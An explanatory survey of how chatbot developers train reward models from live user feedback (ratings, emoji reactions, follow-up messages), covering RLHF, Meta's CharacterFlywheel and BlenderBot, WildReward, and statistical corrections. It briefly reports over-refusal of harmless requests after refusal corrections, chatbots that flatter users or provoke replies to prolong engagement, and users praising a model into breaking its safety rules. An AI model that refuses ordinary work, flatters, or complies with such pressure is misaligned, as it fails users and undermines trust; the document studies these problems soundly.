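# Learning Reward Models from Live User Feedback in Deployed Chatbots

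## Reward models and how user feedback reaches them

A reward model is a neural network that takes a conversation and a candidate response and scores how good the response is. Chatbot developers use these scores to pick the best of several responses and to train the chatbot to write better ones. A reward model's training examples usually come from people paid to compare responses. They can also come from the chatbot's users, who rate messages, leave emoji reactions, choose between two drafts, or complain in their next message.

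Researchers call the chatbot itself the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning. In this branch of machine learning, a system tries actions and learns to repeat the ones that earn a reward. A language model partly fits this scheme. The situation is the text so far, the action is the choice of the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the result is the same text with that token added. But *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) points out that a conversation has no equivalent of winning a game. Nobody can write a rule that computes whether a condolence note is good, so developers have to learn the reward from data.

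### Learning from paid comparisons

The usual way to do this is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used it to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to some 13,000 prompts, then trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors also ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. The team split each ranking into pairs of a better and a worse response, and trained a reward model on the pairs. Finally, the policy wrote responses to another set of prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the policy towards higher scores. The contractors preferred the output of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to that of the original GPT-3, which is more than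 100 times larger.

Many later projects ask annotators for a single choice between two responses. People often find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one, which is why *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) describes comparisons as easier to collect.

RLHF is now only one part of a chatbot's post-training. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists it alongside imitation of good answers and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. AI models now also supply many of the preference comparisons. Academic work finds these about as useful as human ones, but Lambert reports that the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

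### From choices to scores

A choice between two responses contains no score. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952, supplies the link. If a reward model gives response A the score r_A and response B the score r_B, the probability that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The difference is 1, e⁻¹ is about 0.37, and 1 divided by 1.37 is about 0.73, so the formula gives a 73% chance that the person picks A. Equal scores give 50%, and a 3-point lead for A gives 95%.

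Training uses the same formula to learn scores from known choices. Engineers take a language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and train it on pairs of responses for which they know the annotator's choice. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the annotator picked A and 1.31 if the annotator picked B. Reducing the penalty over many thousands of pairs raises the scores of chosen responses and lowers those of rejected ones.

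The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so scores of 102 and 101 give the same prediction as 2 and 1. Rafailov and colleagues state more generally that adding a constant to the scores of all responses to one prompt, and a different constant for the next prompt, changes none of the predicted choices. A score of 2 in one conversation therefore need not mean the same as a 2 in another. This makes live feedback harder to use, because a person who taps a thumbs-up has usually seen only one response, so there is no rejected response whose score can be subtracted.

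Paid comparisons are noisy too. InstructGPT's contractors agreed on about 73% of pairs. Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on the choices of four-fifths of the contractors, and the models correctly predicted 69.6% of the choices made by the rest.

### Changing the policy

A policy trained for a high score will drift towards text unlike anything in the reward model's training data, where the score is unreliable. Developers usually limit this drift with a KL penalty, named after Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. They subtract an amount from each response's score, and the amount grows as the policy becomes more likely to write that response than a reference model is. The reference is normally the model as it was before this stage of training. The penalty keeps the policy close to text that the reward model scores accurately,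 and it also keeps the policy from collapsing into a few high-scoring answers.

Best-of-N sampling is a simpler method in which the policy generates N responses to a prompt and the developer keeps the one the reward model scores highest, either to show to a user or to train on. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used this method with N set to four and a KL penalty to train a Meta model partly on users' heart reactions.

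Direct preference optimization (DPO) does not use a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the policy's own probabilities, measured against those of the reference copy, can replace the scores in the Bradley–Terry formula. This lets developers train the policy directly on pairs of chosen and rejected responses, which DPO still requires.

### The loop in a running product

A company with a product in use can repeat this process rather than run it once on a fixed set of comparisons. The fullest public description of how to do this is Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which covers 15 versions, over about 20 months, of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The work started from Llama 3.1, a 2024 model, so the procedure is now of more interest than the chatbot's quality.

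Each round begins when the company deploys a chatbot and logs its conversations. Engineers filter the logs for privacy and safety and cut them to a manageable sample. Meta limited each character to 3% of the sample and required at least 10% of the sample to be first exchanges. Annotators then label the responses, or the company uses users' reactions as labels. Engineers train a reward model on the labels and use it to change the policy. They test new versions offline and then in an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to the old or new version and compares their behaviour. If the new version does better, the company deploys it and uses its conversations in the next round. Seven of the eight versions that Meta released to the public raised engagement over the baseline in week-long tests.

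Meta used a reward model because it could not train directly on its real goal, which was for people to use the characters more widely and for longer. Engineers cannot calculate how a small change in a network's weights will affect whether a user returns, but a reward model gives them a score they can compute immediately for any response. Nie and colleagues compare a round to a step on a mountain whose shape they can estimate only near where they stand. A step that is too short gains nothing, and one that is too long overfits to the estimate.

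"Live" feedback is therefore a matter of weeks. The chatbot does not change while a user is typing.

### Whose conversations and whose judgement

Reports of "learning from users" cover three different arrangements, and evidence about one may not hold for another.

A company can learn from its own users' reactions, as Han and colleagues did. The person who asked for the response also judges it, and the company can then deploy the retrained chatbot to the same user population to see whether the reactions change.

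Researchers without a product can use published chat logs. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) extracted 186,000 examples of user feedback from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and trained a reward model on them without preference pairs. The users in such logs are real, but they were talking to someone else's chatbot, and researchers can't try an improved version with those same users.

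A company can also pay annotators to judge conversations from its product. CharacterFlywheel relied mainly on trained annotators, who read logged conversations and ranked alternative responses. It also used user signal models, which predict whether a user will do something such as give a thumbs-up, but only in an auxiliary role. Nie and colleagues gave priority to the annotators' rankings because the users' signals stayed noisy even after heavy filtering. Meta's engagement gains are thus mainly evidence for annotating real conversations, and much weaker evidence for learning from user signals. InstructGPT similarly took most of its prompts from OpenAI's customers and all of its judgements from contractors. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that a contractor might misread what the customer had wanted.

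### The case for users, and against

When a model is trained on paid judgements, it matters who the annotators are. InstructGPT's were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and they followed instructions written by OpenAI's researchers. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the model reflected this group's preferences and not "human values" in general. A second group of contractors liked InstructGPT about as much as the first did, but both groups came from the same vendors, so their agreement is little evidence of what customers prefer. Han and colleagues also argue that annotators who follow guidelines express the preferences researchers chose, while users have their own goals. Users also produce far more conversations than any annotation budget could buy, on the subjects they actually bring to a chatbot.

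Paid annotators study instructions and can ask about hard cases, but users have no guidelines. A user's thumbs-down may mean that the answer was wrong, that the chatbot rightly refused a request, or nothing much. Some users deliberately give misleading votes. What people approve of can also differ from what is good for them, as OpenAI found in April 2025 when it withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered its users. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues raised a related concern, that a business might want a model that maximises time on its platform even if its users don't. Paid annotation has similar problems, since Lambert lists flattery and wordiness among the known biases of ordinary preference data, but a company can at least rewrite its annotators' instructions.

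### Early chatbots that learned after release

Before ChatGPT, Hancock, Bordes and colleagues tested this idea in *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (2019). They built a "self-feeding" chatbot that estimated from each incoming message whether the other person was satisfied. If so, it stored the message as an example of good conversation to imitate. If not, it apologised and asked what it should have said, and the answer also became training data. When the chatbot started with 20,000 ordinary examples, the extra data raised the rate at which it picked the correct response out of 20 from 30.3% to 39.7%. When it started with 131,000, the rate rose only from 44.7% to 46.3%. The experiment showed that the mechanism could work, but the users were paid crowdworkers, so it left open how the public would behave.

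In August 2022, Meta sought feedback from the public by releasing BlenderBot 3, a chatbot on a website open to adults in the United States. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) argued in *BlenderBot 3* that paid crowdwork does not scale and may miss what ordinary users care about. Users could give any message a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and a thumbs-down opened a short menu of reasons. Meta planned to retrain the model in large batches.

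In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) reported collecting more than 353,000 conversations and 155,000 pieces of feedback. About 30% of participants baited the chatbot or sent it abuse. The team trained reward models to classify responses as good or bad. A model trained on some 94,000 user reactions was 80.7% accurate, while one trained on about 23,000 crowdworker labels was 88.8% accurate. Adding a cleaned set of the user reactions to the crowdworker labels raised accuracy to 89.2%. Annotators also labelled the test responses, which favours the models trained on crowdworker labels. Even allowing for that, the user reactions added little to the crowdworker labels.

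Annotated conversations from users improved BlenderBot 3's safety filter. Meta had built the original filter from existing datasets, and it scored 51 out of 100 on a standard accuracy measure when tested on conversations from the deployment. A filter also trained on annotated deployment conversations scored 98. The gap overstates the benefit because the original filter had been running on the site, so any unsafe response in the data was one it had let through.

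The same project shows why developers use feedback to train a reward model instead of training the chatbot on it directly. When the team trained a small version of BlenderBot directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, its score from the project's main reward model rose only from 83.3% to 85.1%. When they first trained a reward model on those ratings and used it to label all the chatbot's logged messages, including the great majority that no user had rated, the score reached 89.5%. These scores are a reward model's estimates, not human judgments. For the full-size successor, BlenderBot 3x, human evaluators judged 94.4% of responses good, compared with 85.3% for BlenderBot 3. BlenderBot 3x was trained on crowdworkers' labels as well as users' reactions, so the gain can't be attributed to user feedback alone.

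## What user ratings, reactions and replies reveal

User feedback can be explicit or implicit. Explicit feedback is a deliberate judgement, such as a thumbs-up, a heart or a choice between two responses. Implicit feedback is behaviour or a follow-up message from which developers infer how satisfied the user is, such as a correction or a rephrased request. Explicit feedback is rare, while almost anything a user does can count as implicit feedback. Either kind may have little to do with the quality of the response.

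### Thumbs-up and thumbs-down

AI products most often ask for feedback with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) examined 40 popular products with generative AI features and found that 32 collected feedback, typically with these buttons.

Users rarely rate chatbot responses. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied nine weeks of logs from 372 developers who used a coding assistant inside Google. The developers rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. Rates were higher for BlenderBot 3, possibly because Meta had released it partly to gather feedback. Xu and colleagues reported that users liked 2.3% of its messages and disliked 2.2%, and that 31% of users gave some rating. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) cites an estimate that, for chatbots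 in general, only 1–3% of users give such ratings.

In *Constraining Participation* (2024), a survey of 526 people about ChatGPT, more than half of those who had used the thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons said they did so at least half of the times they used the chatbot. But a person can rate something in most sessions and still leave most messages unrated, since one session can contain dozens of messages. People may also overestimate how often they give feedback. For both reasons, logs are a safer guide than self-reports to how much training data the buttons produce.

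Users don't always agree on what thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons rate. When Frik and colleagues watched 13 eBay users try a prototype feedback tool, some thought the thumbs rated the content the AI had just generated, and others thought they rated the whole feature. When participants imagined a more serious problem, such as harmful output, some skipped the thumbs and looked for a way to report it. Thumbs-down data may therefore miss some of the worst responses. The balance of positive and negative ratings also depends on the design, because the 32 products almost always asked for complaints but much less often for praise.

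Xu and colleagues checked users' ratings against crowdworkers' judgements. The crowdworkers called 89.7% of the liked messages good, but they also called 82.5% of the unrated messages good, so a thumbs-up added little information. A thumbs-down, which came with a reason, was more informative. The crowdworkers rated as good 38% of the messages that users had marked "off topic" and 53% of those marked "nonsensical". The crowdworkers still often disagreed with users, and some of that may be the crowdworkers' error, since they didn't know what the user had wanted.

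### Emoji reactions

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a message and choose a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. Han and colleagues found that about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages receive one. The long press probably lowers this rate, since Frik and colleagues found that people find it harder to discover controls that require a long press than controls they can see.

Love reactions are concentrated in certain kinds of conversation, including emotional bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing. Han and colleagues read examples and found that users usually gave these reactions to encouraging messages, friendly closing messages, and factual answers that users seemed to think were correct. The reward model they trained on these reactions was poor at telling factual responses from non-factual ones. They concluded that it would probably be useful only for improving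 the chatbot's tone or style.

### Choosing between responses and asking for another

A product can also show two responses to the same prompt and ask the user which is better. On Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing models, a visitor asks a question, sees answers from two anonymous models and ranks them (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025, *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*).

A user's choice between two responses fits the Bradley–Terry formula directly, because the same person has seen both. The company also controls how many choices it collects by deciding how often to interrupt people with a second response. But a user may pick the longer or better-formatted answer without checking either one. The data also depend on where they are collected. People visit Chatbot Arena to test models, and Liu and colleagues found that its conversations are shorter than those in WildChat, the public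 collection of chatbot logs, and contain more odd cases and poorly defined tasks.

Regeneration is a request for a new response to an unchanged prompt. It suggests that the first response was unsatisfactory, but a user naming a cat may just want more options. It also doesn't show that the second response was better, so developers need more evidence before they treat the two as a ranked pair. Nie and colleagues list regeneration among the behaviours of Meta's users but don't report its rate or include it in the five signals they tested.

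### Continuing the conversation

One signal Nie and colleagues tested was whether the user sent another message within 10 minutes. Every response gets a label this way, so these labels are far more plentiful than ratings. At Google, about two-thirds of conversations with the coding assistant went beyond the first request.

However, people continue conversations for opposite reasons. Nam and colleagues found that conversations in which developers sounded frustrated averaged about 10 turns, compared with 6 for positive conversations and 4 for neutral ones. The frustrated developers kept typing because they still had a problem. A satisfied user may leave after one complete answer.

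An early experiment tested the effect of choosing chatbot responses likely to prolong the conversation. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) labelled 3.1 million BlenderBot messages by what the user did next. One set of labels recorded whether the user replied, another whether the reply had at least 20 words, and others whether its tone was positive or joyful. For each set, the team trained a small model to predict the label from the conversation and the chatbot's message. A 3-billion-parameter version of BlenderBot then generated 20 candidate responses, and the team kept the one with the highest predicted score.

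Crowdworkers compared these responses with the chatbot's ordinary ones. The table's second column shows the percentage of comparisons the new responses won minus the percentage they lost. The remaining columns show how often GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, judged that a response had each property.

| Response chosen to get | Wins minus losses | Controversial | Unfriendly | Seeks information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
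| Ordinary response | – | 17.0% | 9.0% | 32.5% |
| Any reply | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% | 47.5% |
| A reply of 20 or more words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% | 46.0% |
| A positive or neutral reply of 5 or more words | +8.5 | 13.0% | 6.0% | 60.0% |
| A joyful reply of 5 or more words | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% | 49.0% |

Selecting for any reply made the chatbot more controversial but no better liked. Pang and colleagues suggest that it was provoking people into answering. Selecting for long replies produced the largest gain with crowdworkers, but it also made the chatbot unfriendly more often, and a long reply can also be a complaint. Selecting for joy halved the share of controversial messages, though Pang and colleagues warn that it could also steer the chatbot away from serious subjects, such as injustice or a user's bad day. Every version asked for information more often, perhaps because questions are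 an easy way to get replies. The chatbot was tiny by current standards, so the exact numbers are mainly of historical interest, but a stronger model could learn the same tactics.

### Returning another day

Companies care about retention, meaning whether users come back. Han and colleagues compared the feedback new users gave on their first day with whether those users were active 8 to 14 days later. A 10-percentage-point rise in a user's ratio of Love reactions was associated with 8% higher odds of retention. The same rise in the thumbs-up ratio was associated with 5% higher odds, and in the thumbs-down ratio with 7% lower odds.

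These effects are smaller than they may sound. Odds are the chance of returning divided by the chance of not returning, so if 40% of users return, raising the odds by 8% increases that share to 41.9%. A 10-point rise is also very large. If it refers to the share of messages that receive a heart, it means one extra heart in every ten messages, when the average is about one in a thousand.

The correlation doesn't show that earning more Love reactions would bring people back. Someone who enjoys talking to an AI companion may both send more Love reactions and return more often, whatever the chatbot writes. Han and colleagues adjusted for several differences between users, including how many prompts they sent and how often they generated images on the first day, but such counts can't fully capture how much a person likes the idea of a chatbot. A company could test this by randomly giving some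 users a chatbot trained to earn more Love reactions and counting who returns. Han and colleagues ran an A/B test of such a chatbot, but they reported the rate of Love reactions, not how many users returned.

Nam and colleagues found a similarly weak link at Google between the sentiment of developers' messages over four weeks and whether those developers used the assistant in the next four. The correlation was 0.15, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. They caution that this doesn't establish a cause, because many other things affect whether a developer keeps using a tool.

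Retention is also hard to use for training. The signal arrives days after the conversation, and a user's decision to return may follow dozens of responses, with no indication of which ones mattered. Han and colleagues report that such long-term signals can be much harder to model than reactions to a single message.

### The content of the next message

A user's next message can show whether they liked a response and what was wrong with it, but most follow-up messages show neither. Peng and colleagues sampled 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat and had a language model classify them. About 82% were neutral, 17% negative and 1% positive. They then read 200 of the messages and found that about 86% of the neutral ones were new requests unrelated to the previous response. The rest were questions on the same topic, which might be a sign of interest.

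Google's developers showed a similar imbalance, with negative sentiment in about 7% of turns and positive in about 1%. Nam and colleagues' explanation is that users often have to point out a problem to get a better response, but gain nothing by praising a good one. A lack of praise is therefore weak evidence of dissatisfaction.

Liu and colleagues found much more feedback, probably mostly because they defined it more broadly. They counted a message as negative feedback if it rephrased the request, pointed out an error, supplied a correction or asked for something missing. By this standard, asking the chatbot to label an axis on a chart is negative feedback, though it may just be the next step in making the chart. The researchers annotated every user message after the first in 109 conversations. In 34 randomly chosen WildChat conversations, 30 of the users' second messages contained feedback.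 The sample is small, but the gap from Peng and colleagues' 18% is too large to be chance.

Most feedback was negative. It was especially common later in conversations, where it made up more than half of users' messages. Feedback was concentrated in later messages in the Chatbot Arena logs but spread more evenly in WildChat. A developer who studies only the first exchange would miss much of it.

Liu and colleagues found that the prompts leading to praise, which was rare, were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen prompts in both collections. When they read examples, they found users praising the chatbot for answering inappropriate requests it could have refused. In the Chatbot Arena logs, many of these users were trying to break the model's safety rules and used praise to encourage it to continue. A reward model trained on such praise would learn to favour complying with harmful requests.

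Liu and colleagues found little sign that anger at refusals explains many of the complaints. Refusals made up less than 3% of responses in both collections and were about equally common whether the user's feedback was positive or negative. Peng and colleagues did find some complaints about justified refusals. Developers have to remove these complaints, even though they are rare, because training on them would penalise the chatbot for behaving correctly.

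A user's tone is an imperfect guide to the quality of a response, even when the user is sincere. Nam and colleagues point out that a developer may be annoyed by a correct answer they don't understand, or pleased with code that contains a subtle error.

### Four biases in models of user signals

Nie and colleagues found four ways in which their user signal models, which predict actions such as a thumbs-up, learned the wrong lesson.

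Delayed feedback can mislead a reward model. Suppose a user asks for a holiday plan and the chatbot asks about the budget. The user answers and later gives the finished plan a thumbs-up, but never rates the question that made it useful. A reward model trained on many such conversations learns to score long answers above clarifying questions.

Users also tend to give praise at the end of a conversation. A user who got help with a cover letter might type "thanks, good night" and then give a thumbs-up to the chatbot's goodbye. The training data then records praise for the goodbye, though the user meant it for the letter. In Han and colleagues' data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart. Nie and colleagues connect this bias to sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, because the ends of conversations are full of pleasantries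 and flattery.

A third bias arises because the share of positive ratings varies with what people use the chatbot for. Suppose 90% of ratings are positive in romantic role-play but only 50% in image generation. A reward model can predict many ratings correctly just by recognising the type of conversation. It would then give two competing replies in the same role-play almost the same high score, so its scores would not help in choosing between them.

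Finally, a user's mood carries over from earlier turns. Someone who has repeatedly thanked the chatbot while working on a wedding speech may give a thumbs-up to a mediocre final edit. The reward model can predict that rating from the earlier thanks without learning anything about the edit. A user who is still angry about an earlier mistake may also reject a correct fix.

Because of these biases, Nie and colleagues judged the models unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning. The models did better at comparing whole versions of the chatbot. In a small study, the models that predicted continued conversation and thumbs-up ratings largely agreed with the reward model trained on annotators' rankings. Some of the biases probably cancel out when both versions answer the same prompts.

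### Whose conversations developers can use

Conversations that users rate differ from unrated ones. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looked for conversations in which Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. A small model first filtered out conversations with little sign of this. It kept about 7% of 1.5 million randomly sampled interactions from December 2025, but about 22% of 5,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. The two samples may cover different dates, and longer conversations give users more chances to rate a reply. Even so, the threefold difference suggests that ratings over-represent intense personal conversations and under-represent routine requests.

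Consent and privacy filtering narrow the data further. Meta's public BlenderBot 3 dataset contains only conversations that users agreed to share. WildChat's users got free access to GPT models in exchange for their logs, so people unwilling to make that trade are missing. The privacy filter on the logs of Meta's AI characters probably removes many conversations about job applications, legal letters and other tasks that involve personal details.

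Opt-outs have a similar effect, because the reward model learns only from users who allow their conversations to be used for training. If people who discuss their health or their employer's business opt out more often, the training data will contain fewer examples of what they consider a good answer, and collecting more data from everyone else won't fix that. A company can give extra weight to under-represented languages or countries because it knows where its users are, but it has no comparable way to correct for preferences that appear only in conversations it can't use.

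## Turning feedback into training labels

Chat logs contain the conversations and responses for training a reward model, but developers have to create the labels from clicks, follow-up messages or annotators' judgements.

### Grading follow-up messages

Peng and colleagues built WildFB, the dataset behind their WildReward model, from users' follow-up messages in WildChat. They first used hand-written rules to remove conversations that are hard to judge from text alone, such as those that involved images, needed a web search, or referred to a document missing from the log. They also removed very short messages, conversations with more than 20 turns of history, and text in languages other than English and Chinese.

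Next, gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, sorted the follow-up messages into five levels. The examples here are invented.

| Level | Example of a follow-up message | Grade in WildFB |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit rejection | "That's useless." | 1 |
| Error correction | "You left out the second column." | 2 |
| Neutral | "Now write a poem about autumn." | Dropped |
| Positive engagement | "Nice idea! Would it work for a bigger team?" | 3 |
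| Explicit satisfaction | "Perfect, that fixed it." | 4 |

Under its instructions, gpt-oss-120b had to choose "neutral" unless it had strong evidence for another label. Peng and colleagues later dropped the neutral messages, so this rule kept many doubtful labels out of the dataset. But when a message was unclear, the model could instead judge the chatbot's response, and mark a good one as positive engagement or a poor one as a rejection. Any labels produced this way record gpt-oss-120b's assessment of the response, not the user's.

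Praise was scarce, so Peng and colleagues looked for more of it among the neutral messages. Suppose a user asks about a spreadsheet formula, asks a related question, and then thanks the chatbot. The thanks directly rates only the last answer, but the earlier one was probably good too. They therefore relabelled a neutral message as positive if it came within two turns of a positive one and had a similar meaning, as measured by a small language model. This added about 12,310 examples and enlarged the positive group by 29%. When they checked cases by hand, 90% supported the idea, but they checked only 20. The rule can also label mediocre responses as positive because a user in a good mood praised a nearby one.

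After one more step, which corrected complaints about refusals, 186,000 examples remained. Peng and colleagues read 100 of them and found little noise.

### Complaints about justified refusals

Peng and colleagues also looked for negative labels that came from complaints about justified refusals. They used gpt-oss-120b to check whether the chatbot had refused and whether the request was harmful, and corrected the label if both were true. They made only 572 corrections, or 0.3% of the dataset.

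To measure the effect, Peng and colleagues retrained the 4-billion-parameter version of WildReward without these corrections, without the recovered positives, and without either. They tested each version on pairs of responses from the RM-Bench benchmark. The reward model should score the refusal higher than the answer when the prompt is harmful, and lower when it is harmless.

| Training data | Correct on harmful prompts | Correct on harmless prompts |
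|---|---|---|
| Full dataset | 90.4% | 72.0% |
| Without refusal corrections | 28.5% | 97.0% |
| Without recovered positives | 68.3% | 77.5% |
| Without either | 39.7% | 95.5% |

A reward model that always preferred an answer to a refusal would get 0% on harmful prompts and 100% on harmless ones. Without the corrections, WildReward came fairly close to that. The corrections made it much better at favouring refusals of harmful requests, but they also raised the share of harmless prompts on which it preferred a refusal from 3% to 28%. The average of the two scores rose from 63% to 81%, so the corrections helped if both errors are equally serious. But in most products nearly all requests are harmless, so a chatbot trained with the corrected model might refuse many ordinary requests for each dangerous answer it avoids.

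The 572 corrected labels probably matter so much because the dataset contains few refusals of any kind. Liu and colleagues found refusals in fewer than 1% of WildChat responses. At that rate, 186,000 examples would include fewer than 1,900 refusals, and the corrections would cover at least 30% of them. This estimate is rough because WildFB is not a random sample of WildChat. Removing the recovered positives also lowered the score on harmful prompts by 22 points, although they have no obvious connection with refusals, so the score is evidently very sensitive to small changes in the data.

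Han and colleagues faced the same problem with Love reactions, since users rarely send a heart to a chatbot that has just refused them. They tried filtering out the examples that led the reward model to penalise refusals, using a safety classifier, but this helped only slightly. They left most of those examples in and relied on a separate safety reward model when training the chatbot. The user signal model remains biased, but a developer can adjust the balance between user approval and safety by changing the weight on safety, without relabelling any data.

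### Errors in automatic detection

Pipelines like WildFB depend on a language model's ability to recognise feedback. Liu and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They gave it whole conversations they had already annotated by hand and asked it to label every user message after the first.

The model was 41.6% accurate at separating feedback from other messages, 55.4% accurate at choosing among positive feedback, negative feedback and none, and 49.0% accurate with six finer categories. Merging categories can't lower the accuracy of a fixed set of predictions, so these figures probably come from separate runs. In the first task, the model found 35.9% of the feedback, and 61.1% of the messages it flagged were feedback. For every 100 messages containing feedback, it therefore missed 64 and wrongly flagged about 23 others.

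People did much better. Two of the researchers independently labelled about 54 of the conversations. Their agreement on what counted as feedback had a Cohen's kappa of 0.70, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

The harm from these errors depends on how the pipeline treats unflagged messages. In WildFB, a missed complaint is usually classed as neutral and discarded, so the dataset only loses an example. A false alarm does more damage because it adds a wrong label. If a developer instead treated every unflagged message as a sign of satisfaction, each missed complaint would be mislabeled as positive feedback.

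WildFB is probably more accurate than Liu and colleagues' figures suggest. Peng and colleagues used a larger, newer model and a narrower definition of feedback, and when they checked the model's positive and negative labels by hand, most were right. But Liu and colleagues' figures are a good reason for anyone building such a pipeline to annotate some whole conversations and measure its errors.

A correctly detected complaint can still be a poor label. Suppose someone asks for a pasta recipe, gets a good one, and then says it should be vegan. Labeling that recipe as bad would train the reward model to penalize good recipes for not meeting a requirement the user hadn't yet mentioned. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) extracted complaints from public conversations and had Gemini 3 Flash judge whether each one should apply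 to everyone who asks the same question. It judged that only 47.9% should. A human reviewer checked 165 of these judgments and agreed with 86.1% of them.

A developer could also ask a stronger model whether each complaint is right, but Don-Yehiya and colleagues found a problem with this in the same paper. They had a model plant errors in good answers to 500 difficult questions. Other models then revised the answers, with or without simulated user feedback about the error. The feedback raised the share of errors fixed from 42.7% to 77.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and from 86.3% to 95.6% for Gemini 3 Flash.

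For cases in which only the revision made with feedback had fixed the error, the researchers then had a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, choose the better revision. It chose the corrected answer in 80.9% of Qwen's cases but only 54.6% of Gemini 3 Flash's. The errors that a capable model missed without a user's help were often hard for the judge to detect too. So a filter that keeps only the complaints a judge model confirms may discard some of the most informative ones.

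### Correcting for oversampling

Clicks don't have to be interpreted by a language model, but they can be very rare. Han and colleagues labelled each response 1 if it received a heart and 0 if it didn't. Only 0.1% of messages received a heart, so a random batch of 1,000 examples would contain about one positive, and a model that never predicted a heart would be 99.9% accurate. The team therefore oversampled responses with hearts until they made up 10% of a million training examples.

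This makes the trained model's probabilities far too high, but a simple formula corrects them. It uses odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. In live traffic, the odds of a heart are 0.1 to 99.9, or 1 in 999. In the training data they are 10 to 90, or 1 in 9. Oversampling has multiplied the odds by 999/9, which is 111, so the correction divides by the same number:

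$$\text{corrected odds} = \frac{\text{predicted odds}}{111}$$

A raw score of 50% means odds of 1. Dividing by 111 gives odds of about 0.009, or a probability of 0.9%. A raw score of 10% becomes 0.1%, the average for live traffic, and even 90% becomes only 7.5%.

The correction never changes how responses rank, because a higher raw score always gives a higher corrected score. A developer who generates four responses and keeps the highest-scoring one can therefore ignore it. The correction matters when the developer uses the probability itself, for example to forecast how many hearts a new chatbot will receive or to keep only responses with at least a 1% chance of getting a heart.

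The correction can also matter when comparing average scores. Suppose one chatbot's two responses both have raw scores of 50%, while another's have 10% and 85%. The first has the higher raw average, 50% against 47.5%. After correction, the averages are 0.9% and 2.5%, so the second chatbot should receive almost three times as many hearts.

The formula assumes that resampling changed only the proportions of positives and negatives. This holds if developers copy positives or discard negatives at random, but not if they create synthetic positives. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) tested the formula on tree-based models trained with SMOTE, a method that creates artificial examples by blending real ones. The formula preserved the ranking but did not make the probabilities more accurate. Developers who train on synthetic rewrites of well-liked responses could have the same problem.

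Another option is Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve that converts scores into probabilities. *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (2024) found that the standard version is generally a poor choice after developers have discarded negatives. If the resampling was random and its rate is known, the formula is a better first choice.

### Correcting for who rates

Developers can correct for their own oversampling because they know how they sampled, but they usually don't know how likely different users were to leave a rating.

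A chatbot might have 1,000 users, of whom 800 are satisfied and 200 are not. If 2% of the satisfied users and 8% of the dissatisfied users give a rating, the company receives 16 thumbs-up and 16 thumbs-down. The ratings are evenly split, even though 80% of users are satisfied.

Inverse-propensity weighting corrects this by dividing each group's ratings by that group's chance of rating:

$$\frac{16/0.02}{16/0.02 + 16/0.08} = \frac{800}{800 + 200} = 80\%$$

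Each thumbs-up represents 50 satisfied users, and each thumbs-down represents 12.5 dissatisfied ones. When training a reward model, engineers can multiply the penalty for an error by 50 on thumbs-up examples and by 12.5 on thumbs-down examples. However, large weights magnify the effect of chance, because a single accidental thumbs-up counts as 50 satisfied users.

The calculation works only because the example supplies the rates of 2% and 8%. A real company sees only 16 thumbs-up, 16 thumbs-down and 968 people who gave no rating. It would see the same numbers if 500 users were satisfied and everyone had a 3.2% chance of rating, or if only 200 were satisfied and satisfied users rated more often than dissatisfied ones. More ratings in the same proportions wouldn't help it choose between these explanations. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) describes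 the problem as having two equations and three unknowns: the share of satisfied users and the two rating rates.

A simulation showed how large the error can be. It used responses from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 had graded every response, and 62.5% of the responses counted as good. The simulated users were up to 10 times as likely to rate a bad response as a good one, so a simple average of their ratings put the share of good responses at only 26.2%. Inverse-propensity weighting with a separate rating rate for each topic raised the estimate to 37.9%. This was still too low because the method assumed that, within a topic, satisfied and dissatisfied users were equally likely to rate.

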